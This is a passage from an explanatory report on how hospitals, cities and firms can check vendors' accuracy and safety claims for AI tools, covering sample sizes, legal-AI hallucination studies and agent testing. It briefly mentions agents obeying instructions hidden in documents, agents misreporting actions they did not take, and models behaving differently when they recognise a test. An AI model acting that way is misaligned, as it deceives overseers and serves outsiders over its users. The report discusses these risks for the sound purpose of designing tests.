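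The acceptance standards offer little help with this. IEC 62381 excludes *advanced process control*, which includes model-based software that directs how a plant runs. The draft new edition of IEC 61508, the general standard from which IEC 61511 derives, clarifies how IEC 61508's scope applies to artificial intelligence. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

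A plant can keep the learned model outside the safety function. The model might adjust the reactor's temperature to increase output, while a conventional shutdown system still closes the valve when pressure reaches 12 bar. Engineers can test that system completely, and retraining the model doesn't change the shutdown logic.

The model can change how often the plant needs the shutdown. Suppose the old controls let the pressure reach 12 bar once in ten years. With a 0.0044 chance that the shutdown fails, the plant should expect a dangerous failure about once in 2,300 years. If the model runs the reactor closer to its limit and the pressure reaches 12 bar every year, the plant should expect one about every 230 years. If the shutdown is needed more than once a year, it no longer counts as a low-demand system under HSE's definition, and the plant can't rely on the simple formula. The plant should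 count shutdowns after the model goes live and reopen the safety case if they become more frequent.

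## How much local testing is enough, and what does it cost?

The factory in the previous section needed about 300 trials without a miss to be 95% confident that its camera misses fewer than 1 person in 100. A camera that missed exactly 1 in 100 would complete 300 trials without a miss about 5% of the time.

The number 300 comes from what statisticians call the *rule of three*. A system that fails in a share p of cases gets through n independent cases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for p gives, for more than about 30 cases:

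upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 becomes about 4.7 after one failure and 6.3 after two, so one failure in 300 trials raises the limit from 1% to 1.6%.

The trials have to be independent. If the same ten workers walk past the camera 30 times each, the factory learns much less than the formula suggests. Somebody also has to notice the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the harms of medical treatments, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harms before trusting a count of zero.

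### What can a clean driving record show?

A robotaxi that completes California's 50,000 driverless test miles without an injury crash has shown, by the same rule, that its injury-crash rate is below 60 per million miles. That limit is 16 times the human rate of 3.77 in Waymo's five-city comparison. An average human driver would complete 50,000 miles without an injury crash 83% of the time, and a car ten times as dangerous would do so 15% of the time.

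To bring the limit down to the human rate, the car would need to drive about 800,000 miles without an injury crash. The figure depends on the city. By Waymo's baselines, it is about 450,000 miles in San Francisco and 1.5 million in Phoenix, where people crash less often.

Fifty thousand miles is a reasonable test for common faults. If a car stops in the wrong place once every 10,000 miles, the test has a 99% chance of showing the fault at least once. RAND, an American research organisation, said in testimony on driverless cars that a road test can show basic driving skills but can't measure how safe the car is.

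Testing a claim about death rates takes far more driving. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

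Waymo's 271 million driverless miles nearly match the first figure, which in 2016 seemed out of reach for a test fleet. But those miles span many versions of its software, so they aren't a test of the current version. The American rate also covers motorcycles, trucks and freeways, so it is a poor benchmark for robotaxis on city streets.

Measuring a rate precisely takes longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an estimate within 20% of the true rate requires about 96 events of any kind, so safer cars have to drive more miles before their rate can be measured. For deaths at human drivers' rate, that means 8.8 billion miles. For injury crashes at Waymo's average rate of 0.67 per million miles, it means about 143 million miles, more than Waymo has driven in any one city.

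A city may not need that much precision. If Waymo's true crash rate in a new city were 0.67 per million miles and the human rate were 3.77, 2 million miles of driving would have about an 85% chance of showing that the cars crash less often than people. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would cover that distance in 200 days. The cars could drive those miles in ordinary service, so the city could collect the evidence while limiting the size of the fleet.

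### How many patients does a clinical test need?

For clinical models, whether a local test is large enough usually depends most on how many patients have the outcome the model predicts. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested six published models at different sample sizes. They recommended at least 100 patients with the outcome, and ideally 200 or more. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites a stricter recommendation of more than 250 patients with the outcome and 250 without it, to detect small but important differences.

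If 2% of patients have the disease, 100 events means 5,000 patients. For an alarm that catches about 80% of cases:

| Cases in the test | Margin of error on sensitivity | Patients needed if 10% have the disease | Patients needed if 2% have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±16 points | 250 | 1,250 |
| 100 | ±8 points | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 250 | ±5 points | 2,500 | 12,500 |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points | 10,000 | 50,000 |

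Halving the margin of error takes four times as many patients. A hospital can tell 80% from 65% with 100 cases, but it will probably never have enough cases to tell 80% from 77%.

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, object to requiring a fixed number of events regardless of the model and the question. They simulated 100 validation studies, each with 100 patients, for a model that predicts which hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate. Although they assumed the model was perfectly calibrated, the apparent rate of deterioration among patients with a predicted risk of 90% ranged from about 60% to 100% across the studies. A hospital that ran one such study could easily have concluded that the model was badly calibrated.

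Riley and colleagues' alternative is to decide how precise each measure has to be, then calculate the sample size for each and use the largest. The calculation needs the expected rate of the outcome, the expected AUC and the spread of predicted risks, which the hospital can often take from the vendor's study. For the covid-19 model, where 43% of patients deteriorate:

| What the test should measure | Patients needed |
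|---|---|
| AUC, with a confidence interval 0.1 wide | 347 |
| Ratio of observed to predicted cases | 423 |
| Calibration slope, with a confidence interval 0.3 wide | 949 |
| Calibration slope, with a confidence interval 0.2 wide | 2,137 |

The *calibration slope* shows whether the predictions are too extreme. It is 1 for a well-calibrated model and below 1 if the high predicted risks are too high and the low ones too low. The 949 patients include 408 who deteriorate, four times the rule of thumb. Riley and colleagues doubt that the last row is worth the expense, because more than doubling the sample shows calibration only slightly more clearly. They also suggest recruiting extra patients to allow for missing data. If 5% of records will be incomplete, the hospital needs 999 patients to get 949 complete records.

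Local testing can reveal some faults even if nobody in the sample has the disease. With the vendor's threshold, the mammography AI in Scotland would have recalled about 24 women in a sample of 50, instead of the usual two or three, and a clinic could have seen the problem in a morning.

### The case against small local studies

Employers had the same argument about hiring tests decades ago. In psychologists' studies, a test seemed to predict job performance well at one workplace and badly at another, even when the jobs were similar, so the usual advice was to validate the test separately at each workplace. From 1977, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued that most of this variation arose because the studies were small. Results from such small studies would have differed widely even if the test worked equally well everywhere.

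As an invented example, suppose the true correlation between test scores and job performance is 0.25 at every firm, and each firm studies 70 workers. Most firms will find a correlation between 0.03 and 0.47. About 45% of the firms will get a statistically nonsignificant result, and many of those will conclude that the test doesn't work there. Schmidt (1993) wrote that people who relied on local studies did not understand sampling error and wrongly believed that significance tests had dealt with it.

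A hospital with few cases can easily misjudge an alarm. Suppose it will accept an alarm that catches at least 75% of cases in a local test. If the test has only 25 cases, the hospital will reject an alarm with a true sensitivity of 80% about 22% of the time, and accept one with a true sensitivity of 65% about 17% of the time. With 250 cases, the chance of wrongly rejecting the better alarm falls to about 3%, and the chance of wrongly accepting the worse one falls to less than 0.1%.

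But some differences between hospitals are real. The nine-hospital sepsis study and the Scottish mammography study were far too large for chance to explain the differences they found. A clinical model's inputs also change when a hospital changes its scanner or drug codes, whereas a hiring test asks every applicant the same questions.

Schmidt and Hunter's argument fits robotaxis better so far. Waymo's injury-crash rates in five cities differ by no more than chance might produce, so a new city's first few crashes should not change anyone's mind much. Either way, a hospital or city with a small sample needs to use evidence from other places as well as its own.

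### How can a hospital combine the vendor's evidence with its own?

A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, an estimate based on earlier evidence, and updates it with new results. The weight of the prior should depend on how much performance has varied between earlier sites. Suppose an alarm's sensitivity has averaged 80% across many hospitals, and a new hospital measures 72%. The combined estimates would be roughly:

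| How much true sensitivity varies between hospitals (standard deviation) | Local test catches 18 of 25 cases | Local test catches 180 of 250 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 79.6% | 77.3% |
| 8 points | 76.5% | 72.9% |
| 16 points | 73.9% | 72.2% |

If hospitals barely differ, 25 local cases should hardly change the estimate. If they differ a lot, the local result should get most of the weight, even when it is imprecise. Deployers can't tell from a vendor's pooled figure how much hospitals differ, which is another reason to ask for the result at each site.

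Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models*, applied this reasoning to the covid-19 model. They imagined that London had not yet tested the model and used results from eight other British regions to predict how it would perform there. They expected an AUC between 0.746 and 0.775, so London had little need to measure AUC itself. But the average predicted risk could be too high or too low by about 25 percentage points. The published average across the regions had a much narrower interval because it described the typical region, not the next one. A buyer who treats that narrower interval as a prediction for their own site will be overconfident.

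This sort of prior treats the new site as a random draw from the same population as the old ones. Sadatsafavi and colleagues suggest changing the prior when that assumption is doubtful. If the disease is rarer at the new hospital, the analyst can shift the predicted risks to match. If the evidence comes from the study in which the vendor built the model, the analyst can assume that the model's predictions will be too extreme for new patients. When there are no data to set these corrections, they recommend asking experts in a structured way and trying a range of values.

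Other evidence should get much less weight, however large the sample. If an analyst had given Epic's figure for its first sepsis model the full weight of the 400,000 encounters behind it, no local test could have changed the conclusion. A large sample reduces random error, but it doesn't correct a poor definition of when sepsis began. It also doesn't help when the results come from an older version of the software or only from hospitals the vendor picked.

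Even experts can give new evidence the wrong weight. *Updating meta-analytic research findings* found that Schmidt and Hunter's own Bayesian procedure gave new studies far too much weight compared with earlier ones. The paper also considered a simpler method, which adds the new study to the existing ones and recalculates the average.

Many researchers use earlier evidence to plan a study and then ignore it when they interpret the results. Sadatsafavi and colleagues followed this convention but questioned it. In their example, the other regions' evidence about the rate of deterioration alone was equivalent to a sample of 281 patients. A hospital with only 25 cases of its own would lose a lot of information by ignoring that evidence.

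### What did an audit at Stanford cost?

*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) has one of the best records of the staff time an audit takes. The team audited two models, one sold by Epic and one from Stanford itself, that predict whether a patient will die within a year. The predictions are meant to help doctors decide which patients to talk to about their wishes for end-of-life care. The audit covered primary care, the cancer wards and general hospital medicine.

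The audit took an average of 115 person-hours per department, and 344 in all. At an assumed $100 an hour, the average cost was $11,500 per department. The researchers spent 40 of the 115 hours revising code and presentations, and estimated that they could repeat the audit in 75 hours.

The researchers asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a particular patient died within a year or two, because waiting to see which patients died would have taken that long. Each answer took a minute or two. In primary care and hospital medicine, the answers took six or seven hours, but the team spent more than 20 hours per department requesting them and a similar amount of time organising gifts of chocolate for the doctors. On the cancer wards, two of the researchers answered for their own patients, which avoided most of this work.

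Such answers are cheap to collect but unreliable. In earlier studies, doctors' answers to the same question identified between 12% and 93% of the patients who went on to die. The Stanford doctors could also see the Stanford model's recommendations in the patient record, but not Epic's, which may have made their answers agree more with the Stanford model.

The audit still found a useful difference between the two models. In hospital medicine, Epic's model flagged 20% of the patients whose deaths would not have surprised their doctors, and Stanford's flagged 69%. Part of the gap arose because the researchers had chosen the higher of Epic's two suggested thresholds. About 80% of each model's flags were correct by the doctors' standard. All ten staff members who answered a survey afterwards said performance results would affect their decision to use a model.

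The audit also shows how quickly samples become small when researchers divide them into groups. On the cancer wards, Epic's model flagged none of the 13 Hispanic men of "other" race whom doctors considered at risk, compared with 27% of at-risk patients overall. If the model flagged 27% of at-risk patients in every group, it would miss all 13 about 1.7% of the time. The researchers checked many groups, so one of them could easily produce such a result by chance. The result is still worth following up because Lu and colleagues saw low sensitivity for the same group in other departments.

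### Labels, delay and repeat tests

Expert labels can cost more than everything else in a test. Suppose a hospital wants 100 brain scans that show bleeding, and 2% of its scans do. It needs 5,000 scans. If three radiologists each read every scan, at three minutes per reading, the work takes 750 hours of specialist time.

The hospital could save time by reading only the 570 scans that the AI flags and a random 1,000 of the other 4,430, which would take about 235 hours. Say the AI has correctly flagged 80 bleeds, and the radiologists find 5 more in the sample of 1,000. The hospital would estimate that the AI missed 22 bleeds in total and had a sensitivity of 78%. This shortcut works well for measuring false alarms but badly for measuring missed bleeds, because a count of 5 is so uncertain that the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 61% to 92%.

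If the system works, delay also withholds its benefits. The Stanford audit used about three weeks of one person's time per department but took eight to ten months to finish, mostly because people had other priorities and the team had to wait for doctors' answers. A hospital could avoid some of this delay by arranging data access and labels while it negotiates the contract.

Delaying a robotaxi service could lead to more injuries. If Waymo's figures held in a new city, its cars would have about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. Delaying a service that would drive 500,000 miles a month by six months would then result in about nine more injury crashes, assuming people drove those miles instead. A ten-day delay, enough for 25 cars to complete California's further test miles, would result in about half a crash. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*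 (2016) says that cars that enter service early might improve faster and save more lives overall, but that a public backlash after a crash could shut the industry down.

In industrial automation, the buyer usually pays for acceptance tests as part of the project, but the plant's idle time can cost far more than the engineers. Suppose four engineers spend two weeks testing a reactor's shutdown system on site. At $100 an hour, their 320 hours cost $32,000. If the plant loses $50,000 a day over ten idle days, the delay costs $500,000. The share of the project budget spent on testing would greatly understate the cost, and the buyer has good reason to test as much as possible at the vendor's factory while the old plant is still running.

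A deployer also has to budget for repeat tests. Hellmeier and colleagues propose three triggers: a fixed schedule, an event such as a safety incident or a change of procedure, and a warning from continuous monitoring. They suggest testing often at first and less often once the hospital knows how quickly performance changes. They admit that this is practical only if the hospital can find out which patients had the disease without much manual work. For rare diseases, there may not be enough new cases between tests.

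### Who can't pay, and what would help?

Local testing costs a small hospital almost as much as a large one, but the small hospital has fewer patients to benefit and fewer cases to test on. If it admits 5,000 patients a year and 2% have the disease, it needs a year to collect 100 cases. It may also have nobody who can do the analysis. Richer hospitals already test more, and health organisations have asked the federal government for help evaluating AI tools (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*).

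Automation can remove part of the work. *FAIVOR* (Slob, Akhmad and colleagues, 2025) describes a "push-button" tool for testing models in hospitals. The developer packages a model with everything it needs to run and lists it in a shared catalogue. The hospital downloads the package, runs it on its own computers and gets a report on its patients and the model's accuracy, without sending out patient data. The tool was still under development in 2025 and worked only with data in tables, not images. In the published demonstration, the model's own developers ran the test, so it doesn't show that a small hospital could manage alone.

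Software like this could save much of the time the Stanford team spent on analysis and sample sizes, an average of 63 of the 115 hours. Someone would still have to persuade doctors to label patients and decide what counts as a case. The vendor also has to cooperate. *Establishing a validation infrastructure for imaging-based artificial intelligence algorithms before clinical implementation* (2024) lists patient privacy, intellectual property and the different technical requirements of each model as obstacles to testing, even at large medical centres. It recommends building a system for running new models that is separate from the one doctors use for patient care.

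Hospitals with too few cases of their own can pool them in a shared test. Twenty hospitals with 25 cases each would have 500, enough to measure average sensitivity to within about 4 percentage points. They could write one protocol, share one analyst and estimate how much the hospitals differ, so that each would know how far to trust the average. Each hospital would still need to check its own data feed and count its own alarms.

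### When is a test worth its cost?

A test is worth running when the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds what it costs. Sadatsafavi and colleagues express this as a formula, here in words:

net value of a test = patients who will use the model × expected gain per patient − cost per test patient × patients tested

The gain comes only from changing a decision. If the hospital would switch the alarm on whatever the result, the test is worth nothing.

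Suppose a hospital expects to use the disease alarm for three years. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the alarm catches 80% of cases, as the vendor claims, and prevents 10 serious harms a year. There is a 20% chance that it catches only 65% and causes 5 more harms a year than it prevents, because nurses leave other patients to answer it. All these numbers are invented. Without a test, the hospital should expect to prevent 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 harms a year, or 21 over three years. The alternatives, using the error rates calculated earlier, are:

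| Policy | Expected harms prevented in three years |
|---|---|
| Switch on at once without a test | 21.0 |
| Test on 25 cases, one-month delay, reject below 75% | 17.7 |
| Test on 25 cases, one-month delay, reject at 60% or below | 21.1 |
| Test on 250 cases, one-month delay, reject below 75% | 22.6 |
| Test on 250 cases, nine-month delay, reject below 75% | 17.5 |

The small test with the 75% pass mark is worse than no test because it rejects too many good alarms. The 60% pass mark reflects the hospital's prior belief that the alarm probably works, so the hospital rejects the alarm only after a much worse result. Even with that pass mark, a 25-case test is barely worth running. The larger test prevents 1.6 more harms than no test, but only if it is quick.

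If the larger test costs $11,500, like the average Stanford audit, the hospital pays about $7,200 for each extra harm prevented. That is cheap if a harm means a stay in intensive care. A hospital with a tenth as many patients would pay about $72,000 per harm prevented for the same test, if it could find 250 cases. Ten hospitals of that size could share the test and bring that cost back down, provided the alarm works similarly at all of them.

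With these numbers, the hospital would do even better to switch the alarm on and test it during the first month, which would prevent about 23.2 harms. This works because the alarm probably does good, and a bad alarm would do little damage in a month. If a bad alarm caused 50 harms a year instead of 5, the hospital should expect 2 more harms a year from switching it on untested. In that case, it should leave the alarm off until the test is finished, and even a nine-month wait would be better than no test.

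## Can deployers check the safety claims made for general-purpose models and agents?

The disease alarm gives one kind of answer, so a hospital can test it by counting correct and incorrect alarms. A *general-purpose model*, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can summarise a patient's record, answer a legal question or write code. An *agent* is a system in which such a model also takes actions, such as searching files, sending emails or booking appointments. No hospital or vendor could test everything a general-purpose model or agent might do.

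A vendor's published safety tests cover one *configuration*: a version of the model with particular instructions, tools and filters, tested by a particular procedure, including details such as how long the model could reason before it answered. Deployers rarely use the same configuration. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), guidance from Singapore's AI safety institute, warns that a model with excellent benchmark scores may still fail once a company connects it to its own data and tools. A model that invents historical facts in a chat window might invent a refund policy when used for customer service. If it can also make payments, it might refund the wrong customer.

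Even the choice of search mode can affect accuracy. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) asked Lexis+ AI, a legal research product, 24 questions about state unemployment insurance. When they asked about three states at a time instead of all the states at once, half the answers changed and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%.

Deployers usually make much bigger changes than that:

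| What the deployer adds | What can go wrong | Vendor claims that need a new check |
|---|---|---|
| Its own documents | The system finds the wrong page, shows a private one to the wrong person or obeys instructions that an outsider hid in the text | Accuracy, confidentiality, resistance to manipulation |
| Tools, such as email or a calendar | The system uses the wrong tool or misreads a garbled result | Success on tasks, honest reports of what it did |
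| Wider permissions | The same mistake does more damage | Any limit on harm |
| Further training | The model itself changes | All of them, including which requests it refuses |

Adding documents leaves the model unchanged, so the vendor's findings about what it knows should still apply. The effects of further training are less predictable. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a study of 20 datasets in which training models to reason better could make them worse at declining questions they couldn't answer. A hospital that trains a model on its own discharge letters to improve the model's writing style should therefore retest its other behavior as well.

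### Legal research tools

Lawyers have been among the first buyers to see outsiders check such claims. A *hallucination* is a false statement that a model presents as fact, and courts have punished lawyers for filing briefs that cited cases a chatbot had invented. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Its rival Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content. Both companies used *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software finds relevant documents and the model then answers from them.

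In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of these products with 202 legal questions. They registered the questions publicly beforehand so that they couldn't pick ones that made the products look bad. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it, and counted refusals and answers without citations as incomplete.

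| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers | 21% | 44% | 46% |

The last row follows from the others. Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's 17% only because it so rarely gave a complete answer.

As with Epic's first sepsis model, much of the dispute is about a definition, in this case of "hallucination-free". When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it linked to a real case that another judge had decided. The citation was "hallucination-free" only in the narrow sense that the link worked. LexisNexis later said its promise was "not perfection", only that the linked citations were free of hallucinations.

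That promise doesn't cover the common error of citing a real authority for something it doesn't support. Demir cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. This error appears in 933 of the 2,203. The tracker covers all kinds of AI tools, so it can't show how often any one product fails. But in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author had taken legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

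Magesh and colleagues deliberately included hard questions, such as ones about overturned cases and disagreements between courts, so the 17% and 33% are not error rates for everyday work. Thomson Reuters refused three requests to test the Westlaw product and agreed only after the first results came out. LexisNexis's terms banned automated queries, so the researchers pasted in each question by hand. Some products' answers changed during the study.

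LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the study doesn't cover the vendors' newer products, LexisNexis's Protégé and Westlaw's CoCounsel, both released in 2025. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) observes that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly while the field changes quickly, and that each one covers particular tools doing particular tasks at one point in time.

The later snapshots give conflicting results. Afane and colleagues, who include one of the researchers from the 2024 study, tested features that compare the law of all 50 states. On 1,647 yes-or-no questions, Lexis+ AI was right 64% of the time and Westlaw's tool 58%. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. The research group's own tool, STARA, scored 83%.

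The answer key for that test came from lawyers at the US Department of Labor, who spend more than six months compiling it, and it had many gaps. Of STARA's 181 apparent false positives, 135 were real laws that the lawyers had missed. Correcting for this raised STARA's score from 83% to 92%, but the researchers didn't correct the commercial tools' scores in the same way, so it is fairer to compare those tools with STARA's original 83%. They did check 47 of Westlaw's apparent false positives and found that Westlaw was right about only 5. A law firm or hospital that writes its own answer key should expect gaps too, and should have an expert review the cases where the product's answers differ from the key.

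Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) reports much more favorable results. It compared ChatGPT and three specialist products with lawyers on 200 American legal research questions. According to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), all four products scored within four points of each other and did better than the lawyers. But the market leaders were missing, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. If vendors can see their scores before deciding whether to publish them, the published scores will tend to be the good ones.

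Lawyers also need a tool to indicate when no suitable authority exists. Demir gave models passages from court opinions and asked them to choose the *holding*, or legal ruling, that the court was citing, or to choose "none of these". In 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, Demir had replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so "none of these" was the correct answer. The six ordinary language models chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those passages. The most cautious specialised model did so in 30%, but it also wrongly chose "none of these" for 26% of the passages where the right holding was listed.

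Demir mostly tested cheaper models, each with the shortest reasoning time it allowed other than none, so a firm that uses a stronger model can't assume the same rates. But the firm can use the same method by including questions with no right answer in its own test. Demir also found that accepting one model's answer only when a second model agreed halved the wrong citations.

### A claim of one error in 100,000

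In August 2023 Pieces Technologies (2023), a Dallas company, announced that its AI had written more than a million summaries of hospital patients' conditions, with a hallucination rate of "<.001". Read as a proportion, that is less than one in 1,000. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company also claimed a "critical" rate below 0.001% and a "severe" rate below 1 per 100,000, which are the same limit and a hundred times lower. If the rates are per summary, a million summaries could include up to 1,000 errors at one in 1,000, or up to 10 at one in 100,000.

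To confirm that fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries contain a severe error, a hospital would have to check about 300,000 without finding one, by the rule of three. At two minutes each, that would take 10,000 hours. Disproving the claim takes far less work. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, a hospital that checked 300 summaries would have only a 0.3% chance of finding a severe error, so finding one would be good evidence against the claim, provided the hospital and the vendor agreed on what "severe" meant.

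At least four major Texas hospitals were sending patient data to Pieces when the state's attorney general investigated the company. The office concluded that the advertised rates were "likely inaccurate", and a settlement went to a court for approval in late August 2024. The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* reports that Pieces paid no penalty but agreed, for five years, to explain what its accuracy figures mean and how it calculates them. It must also tell customers about its training data, intended uses and known risks. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds that, instead of explaining its figures, Pieces can have an outside auditor substantiate them.

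Pieces denied any wrongdoing. It told The HIPAA Journal that its rates came from an independently developed system for grading errors by severity, and that the industry has no standard one. The lack of a standard seems a fair defence of using its own definition, but it also gave hospitals more reason to want that definition in writing. The settlement doesn't give the true error rate. *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (Rangel, 2024) quotes the attorney general's advice that hospitals must consider for themselves whether AI products are appropriate. Dallas Innovates' *Dallas’ Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches ‘SmarterNotes’ Clinical AI Solution* reports that another company has since bought Pieces and built its technology into a new product. Even a well-documented error rate for the old product would need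 to be tested again on the new one.

### Singapore's pilot

In February 2025, Singapore began a pilot that matched 17 deployers of generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes the results. It comes from AI Verify Foundation, which belongs to a government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The systems included a chatbot for passengers at Changi Airport, a tool that summarises medical reports at Changi General Hospital, an email-drafting tool for bankers at Standard Chartered and a coding assistant. Five of the 17 participants counted as deployers were vendors testing products meant for their clients.

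Fifteen of the 17 tested for inaccurate answers. Off-the-shelf benchmarks were little help, because no public benchmark covers the contents of a company's own files. Thirteen said it was hard to find or create suitable test data, by far the most common difficulty. Five had trouble with confidentiality rules, and another five with slow or limited access to the system. Four couldn't see the system's intermediate steps, and four struggled to get enough time from experts. Three found that the same input gave different results on different runs.

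Changi General Hospital's test shows why the intermediate steps matter. Its tool extracts facts from a patient's reports and then recommends follow-up care. The testing firm compared the extracted facts with an expert's list, and separately checked whether the recommendation followed from those facts under the medical guideline. If the tool recommends the wrong follow-up, the hospital can tell whether the tool misread the report or misapplied the guideline. An overall score for summary quality might not reveal a wrong polyp count, which is the fact a doctor most needs.

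Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, about as much work as one department's audit at Stanford. Most used a few hundred cases, enough to find common errors but not rare ones. Catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 prompts. In a guest article in the report, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI puts the number at about 10,000, but that many would reveal such a failure only 63% of the time.

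The organisers didn't ask to see the test results, so the pilot can't show how many systems passed or how many vendors' claims were accurate. It is better evidence that deployers can run such tests, at least with specialists' help. The government has since used lessons from the pilot in IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines, and made the pilot a permanent programme.

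### Language models inside hospitals

Some hospitals now run language models on their own computers, so they control when the version changes. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested several such models on questions about individual patients. Some were accurate overall but still made clinically significant errors, so the study recommends them as an aid to clinicians, who would make the decisions. It also says that readiness for use depends on whether a model answers a question the same way when it is reworded, and still works well after *quantization*, which compresses it to run on cheaper hardware. Compressing a model changes its configuration, even though its name stays the same.

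*The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a test of agents at a Japanese university hospital. The researchers wrote 180 questions and listed the right answer, acceptable variants and the location of the evidence for each one. This lets them check whether an agent found the right document and gave the right answer. They published the questions and code but had to keep the hospital's manuals private. Another hospital can use the method, but it would need its own documents and questions.

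Running a model locally isn't enough to confirm claims about privacy. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* describes a system for more than 10,000 employees at University Hospital Bonn (2026) and warns that software flaws or wrong settings can still leak patient data.

### A local test for an agent

Suppose a hospital wants an agent to read patients' appointment requests, check the calendar, move or cancel appointments and write back. The hospital could start with 200 past requests in the patients' own words. These should include difficult ones, such as a message from one of two patients with the same name, a request that only a doctor can decide and a message with hidden instructions. For each request, staff write down how the calendar should look afterwards.

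The agent then works on a copy of the calendar that has no connection to real patients. Singapore AISI recommends giving the agent the same tools, filters and memory it will have in use. The hospital should judge the agent by what changed in the calendar, because an agent may report that it moved an appointment when it didn't. The order of the agent's steps usually doesn't matter, but its log should show that it confirmed a patient's identity before changing anything.

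A single run of each task isn't enough, because the same agent can handle the same request differently the next time. Suppose two agents are each given 200 requests five times, and each succeeds in 90% of its runs. If the first agent fails at random, it will get all five runs right for only about 59% of requests, while the second will do so for 90% if it always fails on the same 20. The hospital may be able to send the requests the second agent fails on to staff, but someone would have to check everything the first one does.

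Singapore AISI suggests two kinds of pass mark. One is a comparison, for example with the error rate of the clerks who do the job now. The other is a list of failures the hospital won't accept at all, such as cancelling the wrong patient's appointment. Even if the system makes no wrong cancellations in 200 requests, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%, which would be 300 a year at a hospital with 20,000 requests a year.

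Limiting the agent's permissions can reduce the risks that the test can't rule out. At first, the agent could propose each cancellation and a clerk could approve it. If the clerks check 6,000 proposals properly and find no wrong ones, the upper limit on wrong cancellations falls to 0.05%, or 10 a year. The hospital can then decide whether to let the agent cancel appointments by itself.

The hospital should rerun the 200 requests whenever the model, instructions, tools or filters change. It should compare the results request by request, because a new version that fixes eight old failures and causes eight new ones will get the same total score. It should also add new requests each time. Magesh and colleagues warn that testing a hosted product sends the questions to the vendor, which can then fix the specific errors found without fixing the underlying problem. These checks work only if the contract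 requires the vendor to give notice of changes or lets the hospital stay on a fixed version.

### What can't a deployer test?

A deployer has the tasks, documents and staff to test some claims better than anyone else can. It lacks the expertise or the number of cases to test others:

| Claim | Who can test it | How |
|---|---|---|
| The system makes few errors on the deployer's tasks | The deployer | Run past cases and have its own experts check them |
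| The system doesn't leak the deployer's data | The deployer, perhaps with a hired tester | Plant fake records and try to get them out from an account that shouldn't see them |
| The agent stays within its permissions | The deployer | Check logs and the state of each connected system |
| The model won't give serious help with making weapons | Developers, governments and specialist testers | Have weapons experts probe the model with and without its filters |
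| The model almost never does something severely harmful | Developers, governments and specialist testers | Run very large numbers of tests and pool reports from many deployers |

A hospital that asked a model how to make a nerve agent would learn little from the result. A refusal would not show much about what a determined expert could get out of the model, and if the model did answer, nobody at the hospital could safely judge whether the answer was right. The people most at risk are also mostly not the hospital's patients, so it makes little sense to expect the hospital to pay for this test.

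A single deployer usually runs too few tasks to detect rare behaviour. Suppose an agent does something severely harmful once in every 10 million tasks, and 10,000 organisations each give it 20,000 tasks a year. It would cause about 20 such incidents a year in total, but each organisation should expect to see one only every 500 years, so almost every deployer could truthfully report that it had seen none. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in use.

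Deployers still affect whether these claims hold. If the results of the vendor's weapons tests depended on a filter that blocks dangerous questions, they don't apply to a deployer that has switched the filter off or connected to the model in a way that bypasses it. The deployer can't repeat the weapons tests, but it can ask the vendor which safeguards were on during them and check that the same safeguards are on in its own system.

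## How could law require local checks without demanding them everywhere?

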